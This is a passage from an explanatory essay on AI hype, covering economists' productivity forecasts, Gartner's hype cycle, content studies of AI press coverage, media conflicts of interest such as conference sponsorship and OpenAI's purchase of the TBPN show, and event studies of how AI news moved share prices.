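| AI saves 37% of labour costs | 4.6% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| AI does the affected tasks with no labour at all | 4.6% | 53% | 2.5% |
| All exposed tasks, with 37% of labour costs saved | 20% | 19.6% | 3.9% |

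The 37% average includes a third experiment, in which programmers using an AI assistant saved 56%. Acemoglu left it out because the programming task was unusually simple. The estimated gain depends less on whether this experiment is included than on the share of tasks AI affects. If those tasks were 4.6% of the economy, the gain would be only 2.5% even if AI did them without any human labour.

The weakest input is the 23%, because it is based on computer vision. A company that wants to use computer vision may have to install cameras and train a system for each job, while a single language model can draft letters, check contracts and write code. Companies could probably automate a larger share of language tasks profitably, though how much larger is uncertain.

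Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind Goldman's 2023 report, replied in the same issue that the costs of a new technology usually fall, so companies would eventually automate many tasks that are too expensive to automate now. He also counted gains from displaced workers moving to other jobs and from new kinds of work. He estimated that AI would raise US productivity by 9% and GDP by 6.1% over ten years. Acemoglu said that new tasks were "not a law of nature". He agreed that AI might transform scientific research, but expected few if any such changes within the decade. Acemoglu's estimate leaves out new products and discoveries, so it would miss those gains if they came sooner than he expected.

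*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) is a more direct reply that used newer models. In its experiment, people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with one of 13 AI models or with none. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute. The paper assumes that better models will cut the time needed by another 8% a year, so that after five years a task would take 66% as long as with current AI. Using a version of Acemoglu's method, it estimates productivity growth of about 20% over ten years.

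Faster workers alone can't explain the gap between 0.66% and 20%. By that experiment's measure, someone in the middle of the decade would need about 64% less time than an unaided worker. With that saving, Acemoglu's other inputs would give about 1.6%. Even if the same improvement is treated as a 174% rise in output per minute, 174% of 4.6% is only 8%. Reaching 20% also requires AI to affect several times as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed.

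According to the current version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had arrived sooner than he anticipated. He maintained that companies were still slow to use AI in production. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US central bank, likewise found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, although use was growing rapidly. They also found that its effect on national productivity appeared small so far. That fits a low forecast, but it doesn't refute Goldman's, in which the large gains come only after half of businesses have adopted the technology.

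### Why a bank publishes both views

The Goldman issue with Acemoglu's interview, "Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?", came out on 25 June 2024 and estimated that technology companies and others would spend about $1 trillion on data centres, chips and power in the coming years. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, argued that AI would have to solve complex problems to justify such costs and that it wasn't built to do so. He said the internet had offered cheap replacements for expensive services from the start, while AI was expensive. He also expected competition to wipe out most of the extra profit companies made from using it.

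404 Media covered a sceptical Goldman Sachs issue on AI under the headline "AI Is Overhyped, Wildly Expensive, and Unreliable". But the issue also gave clients ideas about what to buy. It included Briggs's forecast and the views of two analysts who expected the spending to pay off. Its editors still saw room for AI shares to rise, because AI might deliver or because "bubbles take a long time to burst". Another strategist expected electricity companies to be among the next winners.

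Goldman earns money when clients trade, whether they buy or sell. A fund manager who sells Nvidia shares after reading Covello and one who buys them after reading Briggs may both place their orders through the bank. Goldman also earns fees for helping companies raise money, which is easier when investors are optimistic about AI. Publishing doubts makes its research more credible and attracts new readers. On the web page for the sceptical issue, Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI*, visitors can sign up for a newsletter and marketing emails.

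None of this shows that managers told anyone what to write. The 2023 report discloses that analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking, but its economists certify that the views are their own. People in a large research department will disagree, and publishing their disagreement helps clients weigh both sides.

Goldman's 2026 forecasts also mix optimism and doubt. In March its economist Ronnie Walker found no meaningful link between AI use and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). About 70% of the large companies in the S&P 500 share index had discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but only 10% quantified its effect in a particular use, and 1% its effect on earnings. Those that measured particular uses, mostly customer support and software development,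 reported a median productivity gain of around 30%. Walker still expected AI to eventually displace 6% to 7% of American workers, about 11 million, which is close to Goldman's 2023 figure of 7%.

Money spent on building data centres also adds to GDP, whether or not anyone uses AI well. Analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $667 billion in 2026, but much of the equipment comes from abroad, and Walker put the net contribution to American growth at only 0.1 to 0.2 points. In October Goldman said AI's boost to the economy was nearing its peak, while the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside the biggest technology companies (Cedar News, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026). Weeks later Goldman forecast that AI would remain the main driver of business investment in 2027 (Eastmoney, *高盛2027年经济展望*, 2026). Both can be true,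 since investment can keep growing while adding less to economic growth than before.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner's best-known forecast, the "hype cycle" chart, has no dollar figure. Its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first one in 1995, and the firm now publishes dozens a year. Each chart shows expectations over time as a single curve. After a breakthrough, the curve climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises slowly to a "plateau of productivity", when many companies use the technology routinely. Gartner marks each technology as a point on the curve and guesses how many years it will take to reach the plateau.

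Analysts use their judgement to agree on each technology's position on the chart, considering press coverage, the number of suppliers and what customers tell them. The axis for expectations has no units, so an outsider can't show that a point is in the wrong place. The chart is easier to use than PwC's model, and a manager can take it into a budget meeting to argue for buying now or waiting.

Technology companies care about the result because Gartner's clients buy their products. Many employ "analyst relations" specialists to brief analysts on new products, put them in touch with satisfied customers and try to persuade them that a new category of software deserves its own name. Gartner accepts briefings from companies that pay it nothing, but it also sells research and advice to companies it assesses. In 2014 the software company NetScout sued Gartner over its place in another chart, which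 ranks suppliers, and alleged that Gartner favoured companies that bought more of its services. Connecticut's highest court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because it found that the ranking was a legally protected opinion.

Gartner's hype cycle curve poorly describes how most technologies have developed. In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. More than 50 technologies had appeared in only one year's chart, and only a handful had moved along the curve as drawn. In August 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. It also found that about six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not recover. Other technologies spread without any slump.

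The results of these tests depend on how one dates a slump and decides whether two names refer to the same technology. Expert systems, for instance, survived their slump under other names. Even so, the curve is misleading because it is always drawn rising again. This suits suppliers of a disappointing product, who can present their customers' complaints as a normal stage on the way to success.

Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. The 2025 placement was reasonable for corporate buyers, many of whom were disappointed with their first projects. Yet a few months later, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to increase their spending by 62% in 2026. A single curve can't show that the companies buying AI tools and those building data centres had very different expectations.

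## What does press coverage of AI look like when it is counted?

Media researchers count press coverage rather than judging it as Gartner's analysts do. They take a sample of articles, sort each article, paragraph or sentence into fixed categories, a step they call coding, and add up the results. Even a plain count of articles doesn't fit Gartner's curve, which has only one peak. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counts the articles with AI as a main subject that three leading American dailies published from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. The number climbed to a peak in 2019, declined, and surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT.

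Tone and sources are harder to count, and the researchers who count them seem to disagree. Some conclude that the press repeats what companies say about AI, and others that it is cautious or has become alarmist.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three online workers read each of the more than 8,000 matching paragraphs, rated how optimistic it was about AI's future on a five-point scale, and marked which hopes or concerns from a list it expressed.

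Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. AI's share of the newspaper's articles was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988, as the expert systems market was collapsing.

The low point in 1995 partly reflects what companies called their products. HNC's fraud detector and General Magic's agents would not have counted unless the reporter also used one of the search terms. The rise in fear of losing control is based on few cases, since the workers marked only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern if even one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong, but requiring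 two votes would have missed 41% of the real cases. However, they found the same upward trend in fear of losing control in comments on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015.

The workers agreed on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic only 70% of the time, and an article counted as optimistic even if its average rating was just above the midpoint. So the result shows that the newspaper was usually somewhat hopeful about AI, but not that it exaggerated. Fast and Horvitz did not record who was speaking in each paragraph, which was the main question in Britain two years later.

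### Who sets the subject in Britain

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements or initiatives, according to the institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

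The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* reports that about a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities (around 17%). The press release misreported this as a third of *articles* relying on industry sources. The original figure counts people or organisations, not how much space they got, so it can't show how much of the text consisted of company claims.

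Brennen and his co-authors concluded that the coverage "frequently amplifies self-interested assertions of AI's value and potential". Their percentages support part of this by showing that companies often decided what the news was about and when it appeared. But a count of topics does not distinguish an article that praises a newly launched product from one that criticizes it.

### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

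Vicsek and colleagues coded the tone and sources of press articles about AI. Their main sample is 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, all with AI in the title or first paragraph. Three trained graduate students read them in full and recorded 40 features of each, including whether it focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks. Their agreement was generally above 0.8 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

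Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The table breaks this down by newspaper and by whom the article quoted. The remaining articles in each row leaned neither way.

| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
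| Quoting people with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Benefits lead overall because of the Journal, which published almost half the sample. In the other two papers combined, costs dominated in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%. The Journal writes for investors and managers, and it mentioned economic benefits much more often than the other two.

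"People with a stake" includes companies, their staff, and university researchers who were building the system in question. Articles that quoted only these people were nearly six times as likely to dwell on benefits as articles that quoted none of them. This doesn't prove that quoting an outsider makes an article more critical. A reporter covering a product launch will usually call the company, and one investigating a wrongful arrest will call lawyers and campaigners, so the kind of story may determine both the sources and the tone. Coverage also differed by newspaper. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still dwelt on costs, because the reporters added their own criticism, compared with 7% of those in the Journal.

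Vicsek and her co-authors looked separately for hype, meaning grandiose language such as comparisons with the discovery of fire, and call the coverage cautious because most articles had none. Where hype occurred, it was usually limited to a sentence or two connected to someone in the industry with a stake in the product. Articles saying that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common, including a New York Times piece on what had become of IBM's Watson. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and slightly more than half said that some AI system worked well. Only five mentioned mass job losses.

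That year fell in the dip between the 2019 peak and the release of ChatGPT. Although the study came out in 2026, its figures for the Wall Street Journal describe a time when hardly any of the articles mentioned AGI. They are useful for comparing a business paper with its general-interest rivals, but the Journal's coverage may have changed a great deal since then, and the researchers recommend repeating the study on later years.

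### The year of ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. Its sample is 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription, including the BBC, Fox News, Forbes and the Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, though the increase is given as tenfold in the abstract. Some outlets had barely covered AI before the release, and only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the sample came from the first six months.

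The researchers ran the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI through a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 38% to 45%. Two people then read 400 of the sentences with danger labels, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two-thirds of those from after. In the rest, AI was neutral or helped against the danger, as when a program detects fraud.

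For the second result, the readers saw only sentences that the program had already picked out for the danger theme, so it does not mean that two-thirds of AI coverage was about danger. More than half of the articles still had no danger label. Much of the increase came from practical worries such as cheating in exams and more convincing email fraud, and some came from vague references to "AI risks".

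Company leaders and politicians also became more prominent in the coverage. The study can't show that ChatGPT alone caused any of these changes. For instance, an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and reporters would have written about that in the language of risk.

### Repeating claims and checking them

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the researchers read different outlets and asked different questions. Ryazanov and his co-authors left out subscription sites, so their sample doesn't overlap with the three newspapers that Vicsek's team read, and comparing the two doesn't show how coverage changed over time. The Oxford researchers looked at what each article was about, while the American researchers looked at which way it leaned.

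Results also depend on how much of each article is coded. There was so much to read after ChatGPT that most researchers have coded only headlines or parts of articles. A coder who read only the pull quotes in Kahn's 2023 article would miss Altman's more cautious remarks. Automated scoring of positive and negative words can misread a sentence like "ChatGPT writes brilliant essays, which delights students who haven't done the reading," which uses positive words to describe a worry. Vicsek's team notes that one early study of sentiment found that positive coverage still dominated after ChatGPT, while others found a growing emphasis on risk. Such problems may partly explain the difference.

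The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* argues that coverage is mostly industry-led and generally positive, whatever companies may say about negative reporters. The best counterevidence is in the American study, where 167 of the 208 articles quoted people with a stake in the subject, and 115 of those 167, about seven in ten, also quoted someone else.

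Both can be right, because a company can decide what the news is about by launching a product, and reporters can then treat the product sceptically. The company still gains from a sceptical article if it mostly needs to become better known. A small company raising its first money may well be in that position, but IBM in 2017 was not.

Quoting an outsider is also a weak way to check a claim. The reporters who exposed Lernout & Hauspie's false sales called its customers, and STAT's reporters sat in on a Watson training session. A content analysis would count each of those investigations as one article, the same as a rewritten press release. None of these studies checked whether the claims in the articles were accurate, what readers did afterwards, or how share prices moved.

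### Reporters and their conferences

Reporters who cover AI depend on a small number of important people. Ryazanov's team cites research in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the space that British and American media gave to such experts. The reporters are a small group too. Of 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years, Cade Metz, one of the journalists who reconstructed DeepMind's early history, wrote more than 200. A specialist like Metz learns things that a general reporter wouldn't, but also has more to lose if a lab stops answering questions.

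The business press now needs the same people for its conferences. When Semafor, an American news company, launched in 2022, it planned to earn a quarter of its first-year revenue from events, according to Digiday's *How Semafor’s Ben Smith is building a new global newsroom*. Its editor-in-chief put the share at about half in an August 2026 interview with The Verge, *It’s about ethics in journalism, with Ben Smith*. Flashes & Flames' *Semafor’s Ben Smith on ‘post-traffic’ news* gives total revenue as more than $40 million a year, so events bring in roughly $20 million. Semafor held 97 events in one year, which The Rebooting, a newsletter on the media business, says was less than half the number held by FT Live, the Financial Times' events arm.

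On 17 and 18 November 2026 Semafor held a conference on technology and world affairs. The event page, *Silicon Valley & The World*, lists as co-chairs Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Alphabet's president and an investor. Semafor's reporters cover all of these companies. Readers of an article about Nvidia, whether critical or friendly, may wonder but cannot tell whether anyone at Semafor thought about the conference while editing it.

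Morrissey (2026) describes in *The events bargain* a related quarrel that month over Semafor paying the political adviser Jason Miller to book speakers. He sees it as part of the trade-off in building an events business around a newsroom. The newsroom's reputation draws the guests, but the business then has reasons to act in ways that use up that reputation.

Smith defended the mixed model to The Verge by arguing that news is a hard business, that every source of revenue has its critics, and that publishers who denounce one kind usually depend on another. He has a point about advertising, which has always come partly from companies that newspapers write about. But a newspaper can replace one advertiser with another, while a conference needs a few particular people, such as the head of Nvidia, to agree to attend.

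Like Semafor, the technology news site The Information and Axios host AI events. The Information promised "No hype" at *AI Agenda Live SF 2026*, a conference its own reporters hosted in San Francisco on 23 September 2026, with speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Axios listed OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, among the speakers for its *AI+SF Summit 2026* on 3 December. Such events can also produce news, as when Loizos asked Altman in 2019 how OpenAI would earn money.

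Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, hosts a podcast called *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. It appears among the magazine's sponsored pages (Atlantic Re:think, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*). Tani (2026) reports in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that the podcast has caused friction at the magazine.

### Shows that investors and labs own

Investors and labs can also reach the public without reporters. In July 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained on their firm's podcast why they were backing Donald Trump for president, citing policy on AI and on small technology companies. Techdirt argued two years later that the recording was most revealing for how offended they were that President Biden had not met them. TechCrunch and others reported the podcast as news, so the two men reached the press's readers without an interviewer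 choosing the questions.

OpenAI bought the show TBPN, and Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026), a guide for publicists who want to book clients on it, still listed OpenAI as the owner in November. The show was friendly to the industry before the sale. CTV News describes its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, banging a gong when guests announced how much they had raised. Coogan had worked at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, and said that Altman had invested in his first company. Net Influencer, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the show's advertising revenue at about $5 million in 2025, with more than $30 million expected in 2026. One of its sponsors was Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT.

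The Financial Times reported that OpenAI paid in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for TBPN, a show with 58,000 YouTube subscribers, though neither side has confirmed the price. OpenAI then chose to wind down the show's advertising, so it evidently did not buy TBPN for the income. It was probably paying for the show's particular audience, which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described to CNN as developers, entrepreneurs and "thought leaders" in AI.

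Gold and Stelter report in *OpenAI isn't just buying a podcast* that Lehane said the contract guarantees the show's editorial independence, and that TBPN's president said the show would control its own branding too. The companies have not disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise covers the show's budget or what would happen if OpenAI broke it. The hosts report to Lehane, whose job includes defending OpenAI in public. In OpenAI's announcement, Hays said the team wanted to move "from commentary to real impact" in how people understand the technology.

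Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, called the promise irrelevant because he couldn't imagine TBPN running a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI under any owner. A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends such purchases, arguing that a technology company with money to invest can maintain a show's quality if it is committed to that. One precedent is NBC, which the radio maker RCA created in 1926, partly to sell radios, and which went on to build a large news operation. But RCA did not need NBC's reporters to cover radio manufacturing, while TBPN talks about OpenAI and its competitors almost every day.

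The methods in this section could test the promise. Researchers could count how often founders and executives from Anthropic, Google and xAI appeared on TBPN in the year before and the year after the sale, and code how the hosts treated bad news about OpenAI. The show runs three hours each weekday, so there are about 750 hours a year to sample, all outside the newspaper databases that most of them use.

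## Does talk about AI move share prices?

Finance researchers have good evidence that words can move some shares by several percent or more within days. They have much less evidence that talk has kept AI shares expensive for years, which would matter more to the companies now borrowing to build data centres. Media researchers can show that the press wrote more about AI after ChatGPT, but they can't tell from article counts whether anyone traded shares as a result.

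### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share's price change came from a piece of news. Eugene Fama and three other economists made the method popular in 1969 with a paper on share splits. The researcher finds the day on which investors learned the news, then uses earlier trading, often about 120 days, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose the share usually rises or falls 1.5% when the market rises or falls 1%. If the market falls 1% and the share falls 6% on the day of the news, the market explains 1.5 points of the share's fall. The remaining −4.5% is called the abnormal return.

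Shares also move for no obvious reason, so the researcher compares this figure with the share's usual abnormal returns. If those have a standard deviation of about 2% a day, a move of 4.5% is 2.25 standard deviations. On a bell curve, chance alone would produce a move at least that large, up or down, on about one trading day in 40, or six times a year, so a single such move is weak evidence that the news had an effect. But if 100 companies announce the same kind of news on different dates, their chance movements mostly cancel out in the average. The typical error of that average is 2% divided by the square root of 100, or 0.2%, so an average abnormal return of even 1% would be hard to explain by chance.

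This works only if the companies' other news is unrelated. When one blog post affects 20 shares on a Monday, all 20 also react to whatever else happened that day, and adding more shares doesn't solve the problem. Most of the famous AI cases have this problem. The method also assumes that investors react quickly and did not already expect the news.

### Names and news in the dot-com boom

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around each announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than the market's movement would predict. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and it showed no sign of fading afterwards. A later study found that shares also jumped when companies dropped their dot-com names after the crash.

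Investors can learn almost nothing about future profits from a new name, so this is strong evidence that words alone could move prices in 1999. But many of the companies were tiny, and a few eager buyers can move a tiny company's shares, so the result is weak evidence about a company as large as Microsoft.

Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, asked how far the press was responsible for the whole internet boom. They read 171,488 news items from 1996 to 2000 about 458 internet companies that had gone public and 458 comparable companies in other industries, and classified each item as good, neutral or bad news. The press was more positive about the internet companies while their shares soared and more negative while they crashed. From January 1997 to the market's peak on 24 March 2000, returns on internet shares exceeded returns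 on the other companies' shares by 1,646%. Media coverage could explain only 2.9% of that gap.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. News coverage explained 2.9% of the gap, or about 48 percentage points, which looks small because the gap was so large but would be a large effect in any ordinary market. The 48 points may be too high, since a fast-rising share price also produces favorable articles. They may also be too low, because the researchers counted only news about particular companies. An article praising the internet in general could have raised all 458 shares without naming any of them, and its effect would be part of the unexplained 97%.

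Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, argues in *Irrational Exuberance* (2000) that news rarely moves the market in a simple, immediate way. A story draws people's attention to something, they talk about it, and prices may move later, when enough of them expect others to buy or sell. Investors he surveyed just after the crash of October 1987 rated the fall in prices itself as more important than any other news. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, looked up press reports on the 50 largest daily moves in American share prices since the Second World War and often found no news that could justify them.

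Shiller's account is plausible but hard to test. If a story can work after any delay, almost any later price movement fits it.

### Studies of the AI years

The best-known study of ChatGPT's effect on share prices is *Generative AI and Firm Values*, which Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang published in 2023. They scored each occupation by how many of its tasks generative AI could help with or take over, then used each company's mix of occupations to work out how exposed its workforce was. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, shares of the most exposed companies earned about 0.4% a day more than those of the least exposed, or roughly 4% over ten trading days.

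Interest rate news could also explain the share price gains around ChatGPT's release. On the day of the release, Jerome Powell, who chaired the US central bank, signalled that interest rates would soon rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. Companies with many office workers and programmers tend to gain more from such news than shops or restaurants. The researchers also found wide differences between companies in the same industry, which interest rates explain less easily. The gains probably reflect some reaction to ChatGPT, but investors were responding to a product they could try for themselves, not only to what people said about it.

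A cleaner test came when Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI earned returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed ones. Losing a chatbot for a month can hardly have reduced their value by that much. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules, in which case expectations about regulation moved the prices.

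Evidence on AI talk in earnings calls is more common but much weaker. In late 2025 the data company FactSet found that shares of S&P 500 companies that had mentioned AI on their latest calls had risen about 14% on average since the start of the year, against about 6% for the rest. The talk may not explain the gap, because most of that period came before the calls, and companies that sell AI chips, for example, both mention AI and profit from demand for it. A proper test would measure share returns over the two or three days around each call, subtract the market's return, and compare companies whose profits had surprised analysts by the same amount. Goldman Sachs also found that hardly any companies quantified AI's effect on their earnings, so investors had few figures to react to.

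Cao, Wunkaew and Geman (2025), in *The Hype Index*, tried to measure whether a stock gets too much attention. They divided each company's share of news headlines about a hundred of the largest American companies by its share of the group's total market value. A score above 1 means a company gets more coverage than its size would suggest. Technology companies averaged about 0.5 between December 2023 and April 2025, the lowest of any sector, even though only financial companies got more headlines.

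That does not mean technology was under-hyped, because hype can itself lower the index. If excitement doubles a company's market value while its coverage stays the same, its score halves. Cao and colleagues also report that an earlier version of their method rated Nvidia as overhyped in November 2024, when its shares opened at $149.07. By 7 April 2025 the shares had fallen to $86.62. But President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs five days earlier and the whole market was falling, so this one correct warning is weak support for the index.

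### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model about as good at reasoning as the best one OpenAI then offered to the public. DeepSeek had reported in December that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million in computing, very little by American standards. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5%. Even if Nvidia normally moved twice as far as the market, its abnormal return was about −14%. Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, put the losses on American and European technology shares at $1 trillion.

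This news was about a real product, DeepSeek's R1, which engineers could download and test. If a good model needed few chips, Nvidia might sell fewer of them. But it was also reasonable to think that cheaper models might spread so widely that demand for chips would grow, as Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued the same weekend. Nvidia's shares were back above their earlier price by the summer, and in autumn 2026 its quarterly revenue was about three times what it had been when DeepSeek released R1. The investors who sold that Monday were probably wrong about chips, although they were right that something had changed.

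The delay is harder to explain. DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week, during which Nvidia's shares rose. They fell only after a weekend in which DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The product gave investors a reason to sell, but the talk seems to have determined when they sold.

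### A word about government money

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal technology event in California. OpenAI had promised to spend far more on computing than it earned, and she explained how it might borrow to buy chips that could soon be out of date. She hoped for help from banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government. The government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if the borrower could not repay, which would make loans cheaper.

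Friar retracted the remark within hours, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though he said it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In October, however, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

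OpenAI had no listed shares in 2025, so an event study of the remark would have to look at companies that depended on OpenAI. On 6 November the Nasdaq fell 1.9% and Nvidia fell more than 3%. A share that tends to move about twice as far as the Nasdaq would have fallen that much without any company news. Investors were also reacting to a report that American employers had announced over 150,000 job cuts in October, the most for an October in about twenty years, and technology shares had already dropped sharply two days earlier. There is therefore almost no evidence that the remark moved share prices, even though two executives and a White House adviser had to respond to it within about a day.

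### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research, a small firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, publishes on the newsletter site Substack. On Sunday 22 February 2026 it posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, the American economy is collapsing, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the mechanism as a spiral. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. The people who lose their jobs spend less and stop paying their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans because customers can now build their own programs.

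In the memo's story, programmers use AI to launch dozens of delivery apps that compete with DoorDash and pass 90% to 95% of the fee on to drivers. Shopping agents find ways around the fees that Mastercard and Visa charge. Citrini called this "a scenario, not a prediction".

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone each lost at least 6%, while Uber, Mastercard, Visa and others named in Citrini's memo lost at least 4%. The software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%, according to Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026).

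Commentators disagreed about the cause. One column in TheStreet Pro, a service for investors, called the memo the primary reason for the selling, while another noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming tariffs. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, he had responded with steep new ones, and the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States. *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, by the economist Paul Krugman, points out that investors were also worried about a possible American attack on Iran.

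Tariffs should hurt companies that import goods, but TheStreet Pro reported that retailers and Apple were safe havens that day. The shares that fell most were those of software, payment and delivery companies, which import little. So fear of AI probably explains most of the difference between them and the rest of the market.

The memo was not the only source of that fear. Anthropic announced on the Monday that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers, and IBM's shares fell 13%, their worst day since 2000. The same day, the author Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies. For weeks, investors had also been selling shares in industries that AI might disrupt, and Citrini wrote about companies that already looked vulnerable. To isolate the memo's effect, a researcher would have to compare the companies it named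 with close rivals that it did not name. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which is said to have caused a mass panic. Historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. The press may have exaggerated this episode too, since stories about fiction frightening people appeal to reporters whether or not they are true.

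### Citadel's answer

Four days after the memo appeared, Lichtenberg reported on a rebuttal by Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, and that a regular survey found daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". New technologies usually spread slowly at first, speed up as they get cheaper and then level off. Flight said Citrini had assumed that because AI can improve its own code, companies would adopt it at the same accelerating pace.

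He also thought computing costs would limit the spiral. If companies tried to replace office workers quickly, they would need vastly more computing power, and its price would rise. Once a task cost more to do with AI than with a person, companies would stop replacing people.

His main objection was that higher productivity normally makes a country richer. Companies that produce more cheaply lower their prices or make larger profits. Customers then have more to spend, and owners spend, invest or pay tax on the profits. The crash Citrini described would require wages to collapse while the owners of AI spend almost none of their gains. Krugman largely agreed with this objection. He could think of no technology that had caused a recession by wiping out an industry, and noted that video rental shops had vanished without one. He thought the outcome could be different if the losers had borrowed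 heavily, but saw no evidence that they had.

The financial columnist Robert Armstrong also criticised the memo but reported a point in its favour. In Britain during the early industrial revolution, output per person rose for decades while wages stagnated. Gains can therefore go mostly to owners for a long time, although that does not imply a 38% market crash.

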